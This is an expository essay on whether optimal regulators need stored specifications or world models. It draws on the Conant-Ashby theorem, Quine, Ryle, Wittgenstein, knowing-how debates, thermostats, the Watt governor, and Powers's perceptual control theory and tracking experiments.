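The first copiers do better than the individual learners, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and more of them end up with an action that used to work but no longer does. When 56% of the population copies, copiers and individual learners both get a payoff of 8, and copying stops spreading. Although copying takes little effort, the average payoff is then the same as it was before anyone copied.

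Copied information can be out of date. If we trace a copied action back from copier to copier, it takes 1/(1 − p) generations on average to reach an individual learner who checked it against the world, where p is the proportion of copiers. That is a little over two generations with 56% copiers and ten with 90%. Even if every copy is perfect, the action can still be wrong because the environment has changed since that learner found it.

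Later modellers replied that people don't copy as blindly as this. A selective copier tries the copied action first and learns individually only if it fails. Suppose the test lowers the payoff by 0.5. If everyone copies selectively, everyone ends up with the right action, and the copied action still works nine times out of ten. Testing and learning reduce the average payoff by 0.5 and 0.2, leaving 9.3. An individual learner in this population would get 8 and a blind copier 9, so neither could take over. Selective copying therefore leaves everyone better off than if nobody copied.

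The participants in the wheel experiments behaved a little like this. In all three versions, speed tended to drop slightly on a new participant's first attempt. Högberg and colleagues take this as a sign that people tried things out for themselves before using what they had inherited.

The selective copier doesn't need to understand the environment but does need to be able to recognise failure without too much delay or danger. A cook who follows someone else's custard recipe can taste the result within the hour. A habit whose effects take twenty years to appear is harder to check. Testing can also be dangerous, which is one of Bandura's reasons for thinking that people should learn to swim or drive from example. In cases like these, people may have to copy without checking, and Rogers's result is a more serious worry.

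Conant and Ashby expect h to change when the system drifts, but a written recipe or a memorised route doesn't change by itself. Somebody has to notice the drift and find the new mapping. Individual learners do this in Rogers's model, and selective copiers do it in the reply to that model.

Some changes don't need a new mapping. If an egg recipe gives a cooking time for each altitude, a cook who moves up a mountain just has to read the line for the new altitude.

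## Does the theorem require a stored specification?

It doesn't. Conant and Ashby prove that a function describes what the simplest optimal regulators do, and a function can describe the behaviour of a device that stores no instructions. The word "specification" makes this easy to miss. Suppose a regulator follows the policy a, a, b, b, which gives smooth custard in all four states of the pan. Someone who says that this regulator has a specification of how to act could be making any of three claims:

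- The policy is *describable*: an observer can write down a function that gives the regulator's action in each state.
- The policy is *built in*: the regulator's own structure makes it take those actions.
- The policy is *consulted*: a separate record of it exists, and the regulator reads this record and acts on it.

An apprentice who presses whichever button the cook in the next room calls out has a describable policy, but it isn't built into the apprentice, who would press any other sequence just as readily. One could count the cook as part of the regulator, in which case the policy may be built into the pair. Whether anyone consults a record would still depend on what the cook does before calling out each button.

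### The clerk and the circuit

Suppose the pan has two warning lights. In s1 both are off, in s2 only the right one is on, in s3 only the left one is on, and in s4 both are on. A clerk sits in front of the lights with a card that lists the four states, one per line, with a letter beside each. The clerk looks at the lights, finds the matching line and presses the button with that letter.

In another kitchen, a fixed circuit does the same job with a single wire from the left light to the controls. When the left light is on, current flows and the controls carry out action b, and when it is off, they carry out action a.

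The two devices have the same p(R|S). With probability one, both produce a in s1 and s2 and b in s3 and s4, so neither ever produces c. The outcome entropy is zero in both kitchens, and h is the same function. Conant and Ashby's proof uses no other information about a regulator, so it cannot be used to distinguish the clerk from the wire.

Yet the devices have little in common inside. The clerk consults a record, while the circuit has the policy built in, with no part corresponding to the four lines on the card. The right light isn't connected, so the circuit can't respond to the difference between s1 and s2, which the clerk sees every time. With twenty lights instead of two, a card with a line for each state would need 1,048,576 lines, but one wire would still be enough if the left light still determined the correct action.

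The contrast doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the job. An engineer could replace the clerk with a four-entry memory chip. The two lights would select an entry, and the controls would carry out the action stored there. This machine would consult a record without understanding anything. But the clerk might memorise the card in a week, put it in a drawer, and after a year press the buttons without recalling any of the lines.

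### What each line of the proof is about

The table goes through the proof and gives the subject of each step.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| List the states, actions and outcomes, and fix ψ | what can happen |
| Assume a distribution p(S) | how often each state occurs |
| Represent the regulator by p(R\|S) | how often it takes each action in each state |
| Find the distributions with the lowest H(Z) | how spread out the outcomes are |
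| Prove the lemma | which outcomes follow from the actions it takes |
| Keep one action for each state | a new distribution made of ones and zeros, which is h |
| Apply the result to regulators | the link between a distribution and the devices that have it |

The regulator appears at the third step as a set of probabilities. Conant and Ashby write there that its behaviour is "specified by" p(R|S). In mathematics, this means only that the probabilities determine which behaviour is meant. They don't have to be stored anywhere. At the sixth step, the mathematician, not the regulator, removes the unnecessary actions, and the result is a description of a possible regulator.

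In the last step, a single clause, Conant and Ashby appeal to the "correspondence between optimal distributions p(R|S) and optimal regulators R". If regulators are physical devices, many correspond to each distribution. The clerk, the wire and the memory chip all have the same distribution. A result about that distribution therefore applies to all three, but it describes only what they do.

Conant and Ashby come close to this point in their comments on the theorem. They say that because the proof leaves out the inputs, it leaves open how the regulator, the system and the outcomes are connected, and so covers both cause control and error control. This generality is a strength, as they say, but a proof that holds however these parts are connected is a poor guide to the internal structure of any one of them.

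So the theorem establishes that the policy is describable, and only for the simplest optimal regulators.

### From a mapping to a specification

The argument for a stored specification could go like this:

1. This regulator is one of the simplest optimal regulators of its system.
2. Therefore a function h gives its action in each state of the system.
3. The function h specifies what the regulator does in each state.
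4. Whatever specifies what a regulator does must exist as a record, in the regulator or in something it consults.
5. Therefore the regulator has a stored specification.

Line 2 follows from the theorem, and line 3 is true in Conant and Ashby's sense of the verb. Premise 4 is false, and the wire is a counterexample. A falling stone is another. The distance it falls in metres is about 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, but the stone does not store that formula.

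We could defend premise 4 by using "specifies" only for records that somebody or something follows. But line 3 would then be unsupported, because h is a mathematical function and we would no longer have any reason to think that such a record of it exists. The argument seems to work only because "specifies" changes meaning between line 3 and premise 4.

Conant and Ashby make a similar jump from the mapping to a model that "must have been built", though they don't argue in these words.

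A weaker and much more plausible premise is that if a regulator reliably acts in a certain way, something in its structure or surroundings makes it do so. When the cause is inside the regulator, the policy is built in. But this premise applies to bad regulators too. If an electrician swaps the wire's two actions, the policy becomes b, b, a, a, which gives lumpy custard half the time and burnt custard the other half. That policy is built in just as firmly as the good one, so the conclusion depends on whether the regulator acts consistently, not on whether it regulates well. The argument from selection doesn't change this, since an electrician could have found the right place for the wire by trial and error.

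### Fitting a rule and following one

Philosophers of language were debating a similar distinction when the theorem appeared. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) separated behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour that a rule *guides*. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, whereas guiding is "a matter of cause and effect".

Quine imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that both count the same sentences as correct, though he admits that the real grammars differ in places. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, and boys at another learn it from Jespersen's. All the boys end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the speech of all of them, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both grammars also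 fit the speech of native English speakers but don't guide it, apart from the odd rule learned at school.

The same thing can happen with the custard. A second clerk might have a card with one sentence on it: "If the left light is on, press b; otherwise press a." This clerk presses the same buttons as the clerk whose card has four lines. Both cards fit the behaviour of both clerks and of the wire, but each card guides only one clerk and neither guides the wire.

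Quine also requires that a person guided by a rule know it and be able to state it, but only the causal part of his definition is useful here. Requiring the ability to state the rule seems too narrow for regulators, because the memory chip's entries cause the machine's actions although the machine can't state anything. Being able to state a rule is also an unreliable sign of being guided by it, since people can recite rules that have no influence on what they do.

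Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers follow particular grammatical rules without being able to say what they are. Quine accepts that speakers must have acquired some habit of building sentences out of parts, since nobody could learn endless sentences one at a time. In the terms used above, he accepts that something is built in. He doubts that one grammar is the real one in the speaker's head and an equivalent grammar isn't. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. We could ask native speakers which division is right, but Quine replies that we don't yet understand the question. He leaves open that one grammar could be the real one, but asks for evidence beyond which sentences people accept, such as which transformations or inferences they are willing to make.

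In *Quine and Chomsky*, King argues that Chomsky didn't answer Quine's criticism, though King says most philosophers think he did. King also argues that Michael Devitt's approach to linguistics can accommodate the criticism without giving up generative grammar.

Conant and Ashby's claims about the brain need the same kind of evidence. Their function h corresponds to the set of correct sentences in Quine's example, on which the rival grammars agree. Someone who worked out h for an animal would know what the animal does in each circumstance, but would still have to find out whether its brain stores the policy as a list, as a short rule or in no separate form.

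### Using the card

The card specifies which button to press but not how to use the card. The clerk has to know that the left-hand column refers to the lights, that the letters refer to the buttons and that one reads straight across. To adapt an example of Wittgenstein's, someone might read the card diagonally and press the button from the line below. We could add a note, "read straight across", but the clerk would have to know how to apply the note too.

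Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). With enough ingenuity, one can interpret a rule in a way that makes any action agree with it, so the rule seems to determine nothing. He concludes that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do when they obey or break the rule. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) goes through the example at the start of the *Investigations*, in which someone takes a slip marked "five red apples" to a shop and the shopkeeper looks up "red" in a table of colours. Wittgenstein asks how the shopkeeper knows to look it up, and answers that explanations come to an end somewhere. Elsewhere he suggests that a person might simply have been "trained to react to this sign in a particular way".

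The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had turned a similar thought into a regress argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He attacks a view he calls intellectualism, which holds that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers a rule and then carries it out. But an agent can also consider and choose rules intelligently or stupidly. If doing this intelligently always required considering another rule first, the agent would have to consider yet another before that, and so on without ever acting. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

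In one of Ryle's examples, a good chess player might teach a bad one every maxim they know, and the bad player could learn them all by heart and still play stupidly. In another, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil can't see that a conclusion follows from its premises. Adding the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true" doesn't help, because the pupil then has to see that the conclusion follows from the longer list. Ryle also says that Mrs Beeton's recipes describe how good cooks cook, but that being a good cook doesn't consist in quoting them.

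Besides exposing a gap in Conant and Ashby's proof, this shows that no regulator could consult a record for everything it does, because at some point it has to act on a record without consulting another. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with an instruction manual, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know what a screwdriver is or how to use it. If this knowledge always had to come from another manual, the series would never end, so some skills must work without instructions. In the memory-chip machine, the series ends at the circuits that read the chip, because those circuits have no instructions of their own. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* suggests something similar about simple organisms when it denies that "the mirror of nature" goes "all the way down".

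The regress starts only if we assume that *every* skill depends on a record, so it doesn't rule out records. The clerk can rely on the card to choose a button and on training to read the card.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Many philosophers accepted Ryle's conclusion that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version of this view, someone who knows how to swim knows of some way of moving that it is a way to swim. If they are right, every skilled regulator that knows what it is doing knows some facts about how to act, so it might seem to need a stored specification after all.

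Stanley and Williamson's reply to the regress suggests otherwise. In the reconstruction given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the regress assumes that every action uses knowledge of how to do it, and that using knowledge requires contemplating it first. Stanley and Williamson accept the first assumption only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. Contemplating a fact needn't be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light may have in mind the fact that the light is red without setting out to think about it. Contemplating that fact then requires no know-how of its own, so the regress stops.

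The second assumption is doubtful too. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room turn the knob and push the door automatically. They use their knowledge that this opens the door without having to put it into words, even silently.

If these replies work, it is because people can act on knowledge without looking it up first. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a cook who turns down the flame under a smoking pan without thinking has factual knowledge, even though the cook consulted nothing. So their theory could be right about knowledge without supporting the claim that a regulator must read a record.

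Some philosophers think the regress survives in another form. Jason Stanley later wrote that the mind brings up the relevant knowledge automatically, and that it can do this well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson (2017) disagrees in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*. He says that forgetting a friend's birthday is both automatic and stupid. In another example, Suzy has to predict whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but parties that Jack attends usually go badly, so Suzy checks her memory and recalls that Jack is in Ohio. It was smart to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to spend the time on a possible alien invasion. He thinks this skill of starting in the right place can't just be one more fact, because someone may know that money already spent on bad equipment is irrelevant and still be unable to ignore it.

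It is easy to find the right line on a card that has only four. Weatherson's argument is stronger when a cook has a shelf of cookery books and a smoking pan, because knowing what to look up is then a large part of the job. But even Weatherson agrees with Stanley that knowing a fact is more than having it written in "a knowledge box somewhere in the brain", and may consist partly in being disposed to act on it.

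Stanley and Williamson's view has a separate difficulty. Suppose you are watching a swimmer and an instructor correctly tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You now know that fact, but you still don't know how to swim. They reply that a swimmer knows the fact in a practical way, under a "practical mode of presentation". Glick (2015), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics find the notion obscure.

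The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carlotta Pavese's attempt to clarify practical representation by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, representing a task practically means breaking it down into the smallest operations that one can already carry out, along with ways of combining them. This is the closest the debate comes to a stored specification. It also avoids the regress, because the smallest operations need no further instructions. But Pavese offers it as an account of what skilled people have, and showing that they have it would take evidence about their minds, which a theorem about minimum entropy can't provide.

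In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects to the whole approach. She argues that following a recipe already takes skill, so a hidden recipe in the mind would need a skilled reader. If the mind follows it automatically, she asks why we needed the recipe to explain the skill. That is a good question when the only evidence for a recipe is that the cook cooks well. It has less force against a proposal like Pavese's if there is independent evidence for the program, because a program with simple parts can explain a complicated skill without assuming that skill.

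### What a record is good for

A regulator can work without a record to consult, but there are good reasons to have one, such as making the regulator easier to copy. If a second kitchen opens, the owner can photocopy the clerk's card, and a new clerk who can read it will make smooth custard on the first day. A cook who works by habit would have to train the new clerk at the stove. An electrician could copy the circuit, but would have to trace the wire first, and any diagram they drew would itself be a stored specification.

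People can also inspect a card before anyone uses it. Suppose a printer's error puts a instead of b on the line for s4. Someone who knows what each action does in each state can see that the custard will burn, and can correct that line without changing the others. Changing the card to give action c in s1, which also makes smooth custard, takes one letter. To make the same change in the circuit, an electrician would have to connect the right light and add parts that respond only when both lights are off.

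Unlike a habit, a written record also remains after the person who wrote it leaves. For example, the card stays in the kitchen when a clerk leaves.

Ryle accepts some of this. He says that rules belong in manuals for novices, and calls them "banisters for toddlers". An experienced person who is puzzled may go back to maxims for a while, as learners do, but he thinks rules help only the half-trained. That goes too far, because pastry cooks with decades of experience still weigh their ingredients from a written formula, both to match last week's batch and to save their memory for more important things. Ryle is right that the formula is no use to someone who can't apply it. He describes a person who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but can't work out the distance to Nettlebed when told how far it is from Henley. He says this person has the knowledge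 as a museum has its exhibits, not as a workshop has its tools.

Ryle also thinks that practice comes before the rules: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Cooks do usually write down a recipe after making the dish. But someone with a good theory of eggs could write a recipe for a dish that nobody had cooked, and a clerk could follow it on the first attempt.

### Testing whether a regulator consults a record

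All these advantages depend on the record being separate from the agent that uses it, and so do the tests for whether there is a record. If the clerk stops working or starts guessing when the card is taken away, the card was probably doing something. But this doesn't show that the card is a record, because the circuit also fails when someone removes the wire, and most parts of a working device matter whether or not they record anything.

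A better test is to edit the record by changing the letter on the line for s3 from b to c and leaving everything else as it was. If the clerk consults the card, the action should change to c in s3 and stay the same in the other three states. Every custard that starts in s3 will burn, and the rest will be smooth. Random damage is unlikely to have such a specific effect, and even less likely to have the one that someone predicted by reading the card.

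Swapping the whole card tests the same thing more thoroughly. A card that reads b, c, a, c should give lumpy custard every time. There are 81 possible policies, so a clerk who was merely confused by the new card would be very unlikely to follow this one by chance. As a control, the experimenter can copy the original card in different handwriting. The clerk's actions shouldn't change, because the copy contains the same instructions.

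An electrician can edit the circuit too, which makes the line between a record and a structure less sharp. If we move the end of the wire from the left light to the right one, the policy becomes a, b, a, b, as anyone who understood the circuit could have predicted. But moving the wire between the lights, unplugging it, or connecting it to a constant supply gives only four of the 81 policies, none of which includes action c. The clerk will carry out any of the 81, given the right card, and so will the memory-chip machine. We have more reason to call a part a record when changing it gives a wider range of policies and requires less alteration to the rest of the device. By this standard, an angle cast into a golf putter is part of its structure, while a dial that the putter reads before each stroke is a small record.

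Edits can also distinguish between rules that fit the same behaviour, which is the kind of evidence Quine asked for. Before any smudge, the two clerks press the same buttons, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. A smudge that turns b into c changes the action in one state if it is on the four-line card, but in both s3 and s4 if it is on the one-sentence card.

After a year in the job, the clerk might glance at the card out of habit and press the usual button whatever is written on it, so seeing the clerk look at the card doesn't show that the clerk is using it. If editing the card makes no difference, the clerk may still be following a record, having memorised the old card. Other edits have no effect because the agent is watching the result, as Tenenberg watched his sandwich.

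Records in memory are harder to test because an experimenter can't erase a line from them, but the experimenter can give the learner a correction. In Bandura's example, a walker remembers a route as the turns RLRRL. If the experimenter then says that the fourth turn is now left, a walker who recalls the letters one at a time can use the correction at once, whereas one who walks from habit will probably turn right there a few times first. This is weaker evidence than the edited card, because someone might override a habit by paying attention, or forget the correction and fall back on the old letters.

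Editing a stored policy would be even harder in a brain, because someone would first have to know which physical change would turn b into c on the line for s3 without changing the other lines.

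## Feedback devices that store a goal but no list of actions

A clerk who makes custard from a card has a written action for each state of the pan. A heater's dial specifies only the temperature the room should have, not what the heater should do to reach it. The heater can still vary its heat to suit each day of the winter.

### A heater that senses only the room

Suppose a room would settle at temperature d without heating, and a heater raises this by o degrees. The temperature of the room is then

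p = o + d.

The heater has a thermometer that measures p and a dial for the target, r. It multiplies the gap between the two by a fixed number G, called the gain:

o = G(r − p).

The heat depends on the temperature and the temperature depends on the heat, so we have to solve the two equations together:

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

If the gain is 99 and the target is 20°C, a room that would be at −10°C without heating settles at 19.7°C. The gap of 0.3 degrees, multiplied by 99, gives the 29.7 degrees of heating that keep the room there. The gap can't close completely, because with no gap the heater would be off.

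| Unheated room (d) | Heating (o) | Heated room (p) |
|---|---|---|
| −10°C | 29.7 | 19.7°C |
| 0°C | 19.8 | 19.8°C |
| 10°C | 9.9 | 19.9°C |
| 20°C | 0 | 20.0°C |

We can also solve the equations for the heating:

o = 0.99(20 − d).

This is a mapping from disturbances to actions. If we take the unheated temperature as the state of the system, the mapping meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model. An observer who knew the unheated temperature could write the mapping down, but the heater never measures d and stores only r and G.

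If a fault halves the warmth that the room gets from the heater when d is −10°C, the thermostat raises the heating setting from 29.7 degrees to 58.8, and the room settles at 19.4°C. The mapping has become roughly o = 1.96(20 − d), although nothing in the control has changed. A clerk with a list of the old settings would still choose 29.7, and the room would drop to about 5°C. Turning the dial to 18 changes the heating for every value of d, whereas a clerk's list can be edited for −10°C alone.

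Solving the equations together assumes that the room settles at a steady temperature. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, makes the same assumption about organisms and their surroundings and calls the approach quasi-static. The assumption can fail if the heater responds too quickly. A heater that responded in full to its first reading would add 99 × 30 = 2,970 degrees. If it instead moves 0.5% of the way each minute from its present output to 99 times the current gap, the room goes from −10°C to 4.9, 12.3 and 16.0°C, halving its distance from 19.7°C each minute. If the heater moves 3% of the way, the room overshoots and its distance from 19.7°C doubles each minute.

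The heater must also respond in the correct direction. If an electrician reverses the connection, the heater gives more heat when the room is too warm. The equations still have a solution at 20.3°C, which looks about as good as before, but it is unstable. If the room is slightly cooler than that, the heater gives less heat, and the room keeps getting cooler.

### Does a thermostat contain a model?

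An ordinary room thermostat is cruder than this heater, because it only switches the heating on and off. On the online forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway has argued that it models nothing. It compares the temperature with the setting on the dial and operates a switch. The engineers who designed it had a model of heating, but no part of the thermostat predicts anything. He contrasts this with model-based control, where one component calculates how the controlled equipment will respond.

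Others replied that the model is implicit in how the thermostat is built. Switching on the heating when the room is cold makes sense only if heating warms rooms, and the engineers built that fact in, as evolution builds facts about the world into an animal's instincts. One of them added that a thermostat couldn't balance a pole, so it must contain something specific to heating. Kennaway answered that the designer has to think about the pole, but the controller needs only a few suitable settings. He had chosen the settings for a walking robot using physical intuition and a little trial and error.

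The two sides agree about what is inside the thermostat and what it does. The reply is right that the thermostat depends on a fact about rooms, but building in that fact takes only one bit of selection, the choice between the correct connection and the reversed one. The same thermostat works in a bedroom and a hall without information about the size of the room, the power of the heater or the quality of the insulation, all of which are needed to predict how long a cold room will take to warm up. Kennaway is right if a model must be able to predict the results of untried actions. If any built-in dependence on the world is enough, then a keycard is a model of the doors it opens. Kennaway rejects that conclusion, but Scholten, who thought a key must be a model of its lock, would presumably accept it.

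### The Watt governor

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

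The angle of the arms depends on the speed in a simple way. If we ignore friction and the weight of the arms themselves, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g/(lΩ²).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms 30 cm long settle at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 53° when it turns 70 times. Like the heater, the governor leaves a small error. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms have to hang lower, which happens only when the engine runs slightly slower.

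In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered Watt's governor as an example of how minds might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor, which would measure the speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Those calculations need a stored rule relating the valve to the pressure, which is a small world model that Watt's governor doesn't have.

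The philosopher William Bechtel replies in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. He counts something as a representation if it stands in for something else and another part of the system, here the valve mechanism, uses it for that reason.

Van Gelder pointed out that people normally explain the governor without mentioning representations, so the notion seems to explain nothing. Bechtel answers that they use the idea without using the word. Watt added the arms because the speed of the flywheel couldn't operate the valve directly, and the arms turn the speed into a form that can. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between arm angle and flywheel speed isn't enough for one to represent the other. Bechtel agrees, which is why his definition of representation requires a user.

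Van Gelder also doubted that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel replies that representations can be late or wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks has only ever given false alarms, but its alarms still represent leaks.

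Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand for a quantity while also helping to change it. That seems right, since a speedometer still represents a car's speed when the driver slows down after reading it.

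Bechtel's answer to the first objection is less convincing. His explanation of the governor would work just as well if he said only that the arms rise and fall with the speed and that the valve follows the arms. Even if he is right, the angle of the arms represents only the current speed. It does the same job as the reading p in the heater, and Bechtel himself calls it a very low-level representation. An engineer could tell from the arms how fast the engine was going, but not how it would respond to an untried valve setting.

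The governor doesn't have a dial for its target speed, either. Its arms, balls and linkage determine that speed, so changing it means altering one of those parts. The heater, by contrast, stores its target as a record that it reads.

### Specifying what to sense

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, based a general account of behaviour on devices like these. In his *perceptual control theory*, an organism acts to keep what it senses close to an internal target, which he calls the reference signal. The target specifies a perception, and the organism varies its actions as needed to produce it. For example, a cook keeping custard just below a simmer might raise or lower the flame, or lift the pan.

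In *Underpinnings of PCT; ST and PCT*, Powers (1994) recalls that Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* got him started and that Ashby's *Design for a Brain* gave him a more organised view. He says he learned nothing about the role of control in behaviour from anyone who came after these founders of cybernetics.

Powers also thought that Wiener's diagram of a control system had misled a generation of life scientists. The arrow marked "input" that enters the diagram from the left is the target, but they took it for a stimulus from outside. Engineers draw the target as an input because a person sets it in a machine, as with the dial on the heater. In an organism, according to Powers, internal processes set the target, which he also calls purpose, and nobody can adjust it from outside.

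In one of his examples, a helmsman keeps the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north there. An onlooker who assumed that he wanted the needle on the course would record a constant error, even though he is keeping it exactly where he wants it. Similarly, an experimenter who asks someone to hold a pointer on a mark can't directly set that person's target. If the person prefers to hold the pointer an inch to the left, the experimenter can only stop and explain again.

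The formula 0.99(20 − d) fits the heater's behaviour almost perfectly, but it describes the room as much as the control, since it changed when the fault halved the heater's effect. Someone who watches only the weather and the heater could mistake it for a stimulus-response law, with the heater responding to the cold. Powers treats true stimulus-response behaviour as a special case, in which an action has no effect on what the organism senses.

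### Tracking a moving target

Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, tested this theory against two rivals. A participant moved a handle forwards and backwards to move a cursor up and down on a screen. Two marks, one on each side of the cursor's path, moved up and down together, and the participant had to keep the cursor level with them. Each run lasted a minute, and the computer recorded the positions 30 times a second.

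In the first phase, the marks moved at a steady speed, taking 2.8 seconds for each trip up or down. The participant practised until the average error over a minute was no more than 3% of the movement. Bourbon and Powers then fitted three models to the final minute of practice:

- The *stimulus-response* model moves the handle in proportion to the position of the marks, t. Its rule is 0.89t − 0.8.
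- The *planned-output* model, which they call the cognitive model, learns the movement of the marks during practice and repeats it exactly.
- The *control* model senses the distance between the cursor and the marks and compares it with a target distance, which they estimated at one unit below the marks on a screen 200 units high. It moves the handle at 8.64 units per second for every unit of error.

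They did not change the models after that. In the second phase, the marks moved at randomly varying speeds, taking 1.4, 2.8 or 5.6 seconds per trip. In the third, the computer also pushed the cursor up and down with a smooth random disturbance, which the participant could see only through its effect on the cursor. In both phases, the models made their predictions first, and the participant then had a single run with no practice. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle positions and the participant's.

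| Phase | Stimulus-response | Planned output | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady marks | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| 2. Marks at varying speeds | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| 3. Varying speeds and a disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The planned-output model failed as soon as the marks stopped following the old pattern. The stimulus-response model did slightly better than the control model in the second phase, because the correct handle position still depended only on the marks. It failed in the third phase, when the same position of the marks required different handle positions at different moments. The participant still kept the cursor close to the marks (a correlation of 0.94), with handle movements that almost exactly opposed the disturbance pushing the cursor away from them (a correlation of −0.992). As with the heater, an observer could write down a mapping from disturbance to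 action, although the participant could not see the disturbance separately.

Bourbon and Powers add that the participant and the control model can both cope with further changes, such as a different ratio between handle and cursor movements, without adjusting the model's settings.

However, the rival models were weak, and Bourbon and Powers built them themselves. The planned-output model received no input from the screen once it had learned its plan. They admit that it would succeed if it checked the marks continuously, but say that it would then be a control system. They invited critics to offer better versions. The detailed results also come from one person doing one simple task, so they can't show that all behaviour works this way. Bourbon and Powers claim that organisms following plans or stimuli could survive only in implausibly stable worlds, but parts of the real world are stable enough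 for planned outputs to work. For example, a cook at sea level who boils an egg by the clock usually gets a good egg.

The experiment also can't rule out a world model in the participant's head. A tracker could know that the cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. It could subtract the handle's position from the cursor's to find the disturbance, work out where the handle ought to be, and move it 29% of the way there every thirtieth of a second. Its handle positions would match those of the control model exactly, because 8.64 units per second is 29% of the error every thirtieth of a second. The third phase shows that the participant used the cursor's position, but not whether the participant also worked out the disturbance.

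### When feedback is inferior

Conant and Ashby object that feedback can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero, and they describe the cow's error-controlled reflex as only a reserve. They are right that some error remains with the heater. A second heater with its thermometer outdoors could measure d, supply 20 − d degrees of heating and keep the room at exactly 20°C.

But entropy is a poor measure of the difference. Suppose the four values of d in the heater's table are equally likely. Without heating, the room has four equally likely temperatures, an entropy of two bits. With feedback, it still has four, from 19.7 to 20.0°C, so the entropy is still two bits, as if the heater had done nothing. If we record the temperature in whole degrees, every outcome becomes 20 and the entropy falls to zero, which Conant and Ashby say feedback can't achieve. Their claim therefore holds only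 if we record outcomes at least as finely as the regulator senses them.

Conant and Ashby say that another criterion, the root-mean-square error, tends to agree with entropy, although a mathematician could devise exceptions. The heater is an everyday exception, because its root-mean-square error falls from 18.7 degrees to 0.187 while the entropy, measured to a tenth of a degree, doesn't change.

Cause control is perfect only if the regulator measures every disturbance and predicts exactly what its actions will do. *Control Systems* (Stevens, 2007) lists reasons engineers can't count on this, including manufacturing tolerances, wear, ageing and gusts of wind on the dish of a radio telescope. The next table compares the two heaters when d is −10°C and something goes wrong.

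| What happens | Thermometer outdoors | Thermometer in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0°C | 19.7°C |
| Guests warm the room by 3 degrees | 23.0°C | 19.7°C |
| The heater loses a tenth of its effect | 17.0°C | 19.7°C |
| The outdoor thermometer reads 2 degrees too high | 18.0°C | 19.7°C |
| The room thermometer reads 2 degrees too high | 20.0°C | 17.7°C |

Feedback corrects for guests and faults that nobody foresaw, but it depends entirely on its own sensor. A heater can combine the two methods by giving 20 − d degrees of heating and adding the feedback correction. With the guests, this keeps the room at 20.03°C, which is better than either method alone. A feedback controller that accumulates its error over time can also remove the leftover error once the disturbance stops changing.

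Conant and Ashby's objection is strongest when an error can't be corrected after it happens. Their hunter can't use a miss to correct the same shot, and a cook who waits for the custard to curdle is too late to save it. In such cases, the regulator has to sense either the cause of the error or something that changes before the outcome does, such as the first steam rising from the pan.

### A target, a sensor and a direction

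A feedback device needs a target, a sensor for the quantity it controls, and a response in the direction that reduces the error. The response must be gentle enough for the system to settle, but within that limit its exact strength matters little. For example, cutting the heater's gain from 99 to 49 lowers the room temperature from 19.7 to 19.4°C. A list of heating levels for every tenth of a degree between −10 and 20°C would need 301 entries, and one fault in the heater could make nearly all of them wrong.

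The direction of the response is the part that depends most on the world. In a 1995 comment on the Bourbon and Powers article, Powers described an earlier experiment in which he and Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between the handle and the cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, the participant and the control model both moved the cursor away from the target, and each correction made the error larger. Then the participant recovered, but the model didn't. Powers and Marken fixed the model by adding a second level of control, which detected the runaway error and reversed the direction of the first level's response. The repaired model still had no list of handle positions, but it needed a way to tell when its direction was wrong.

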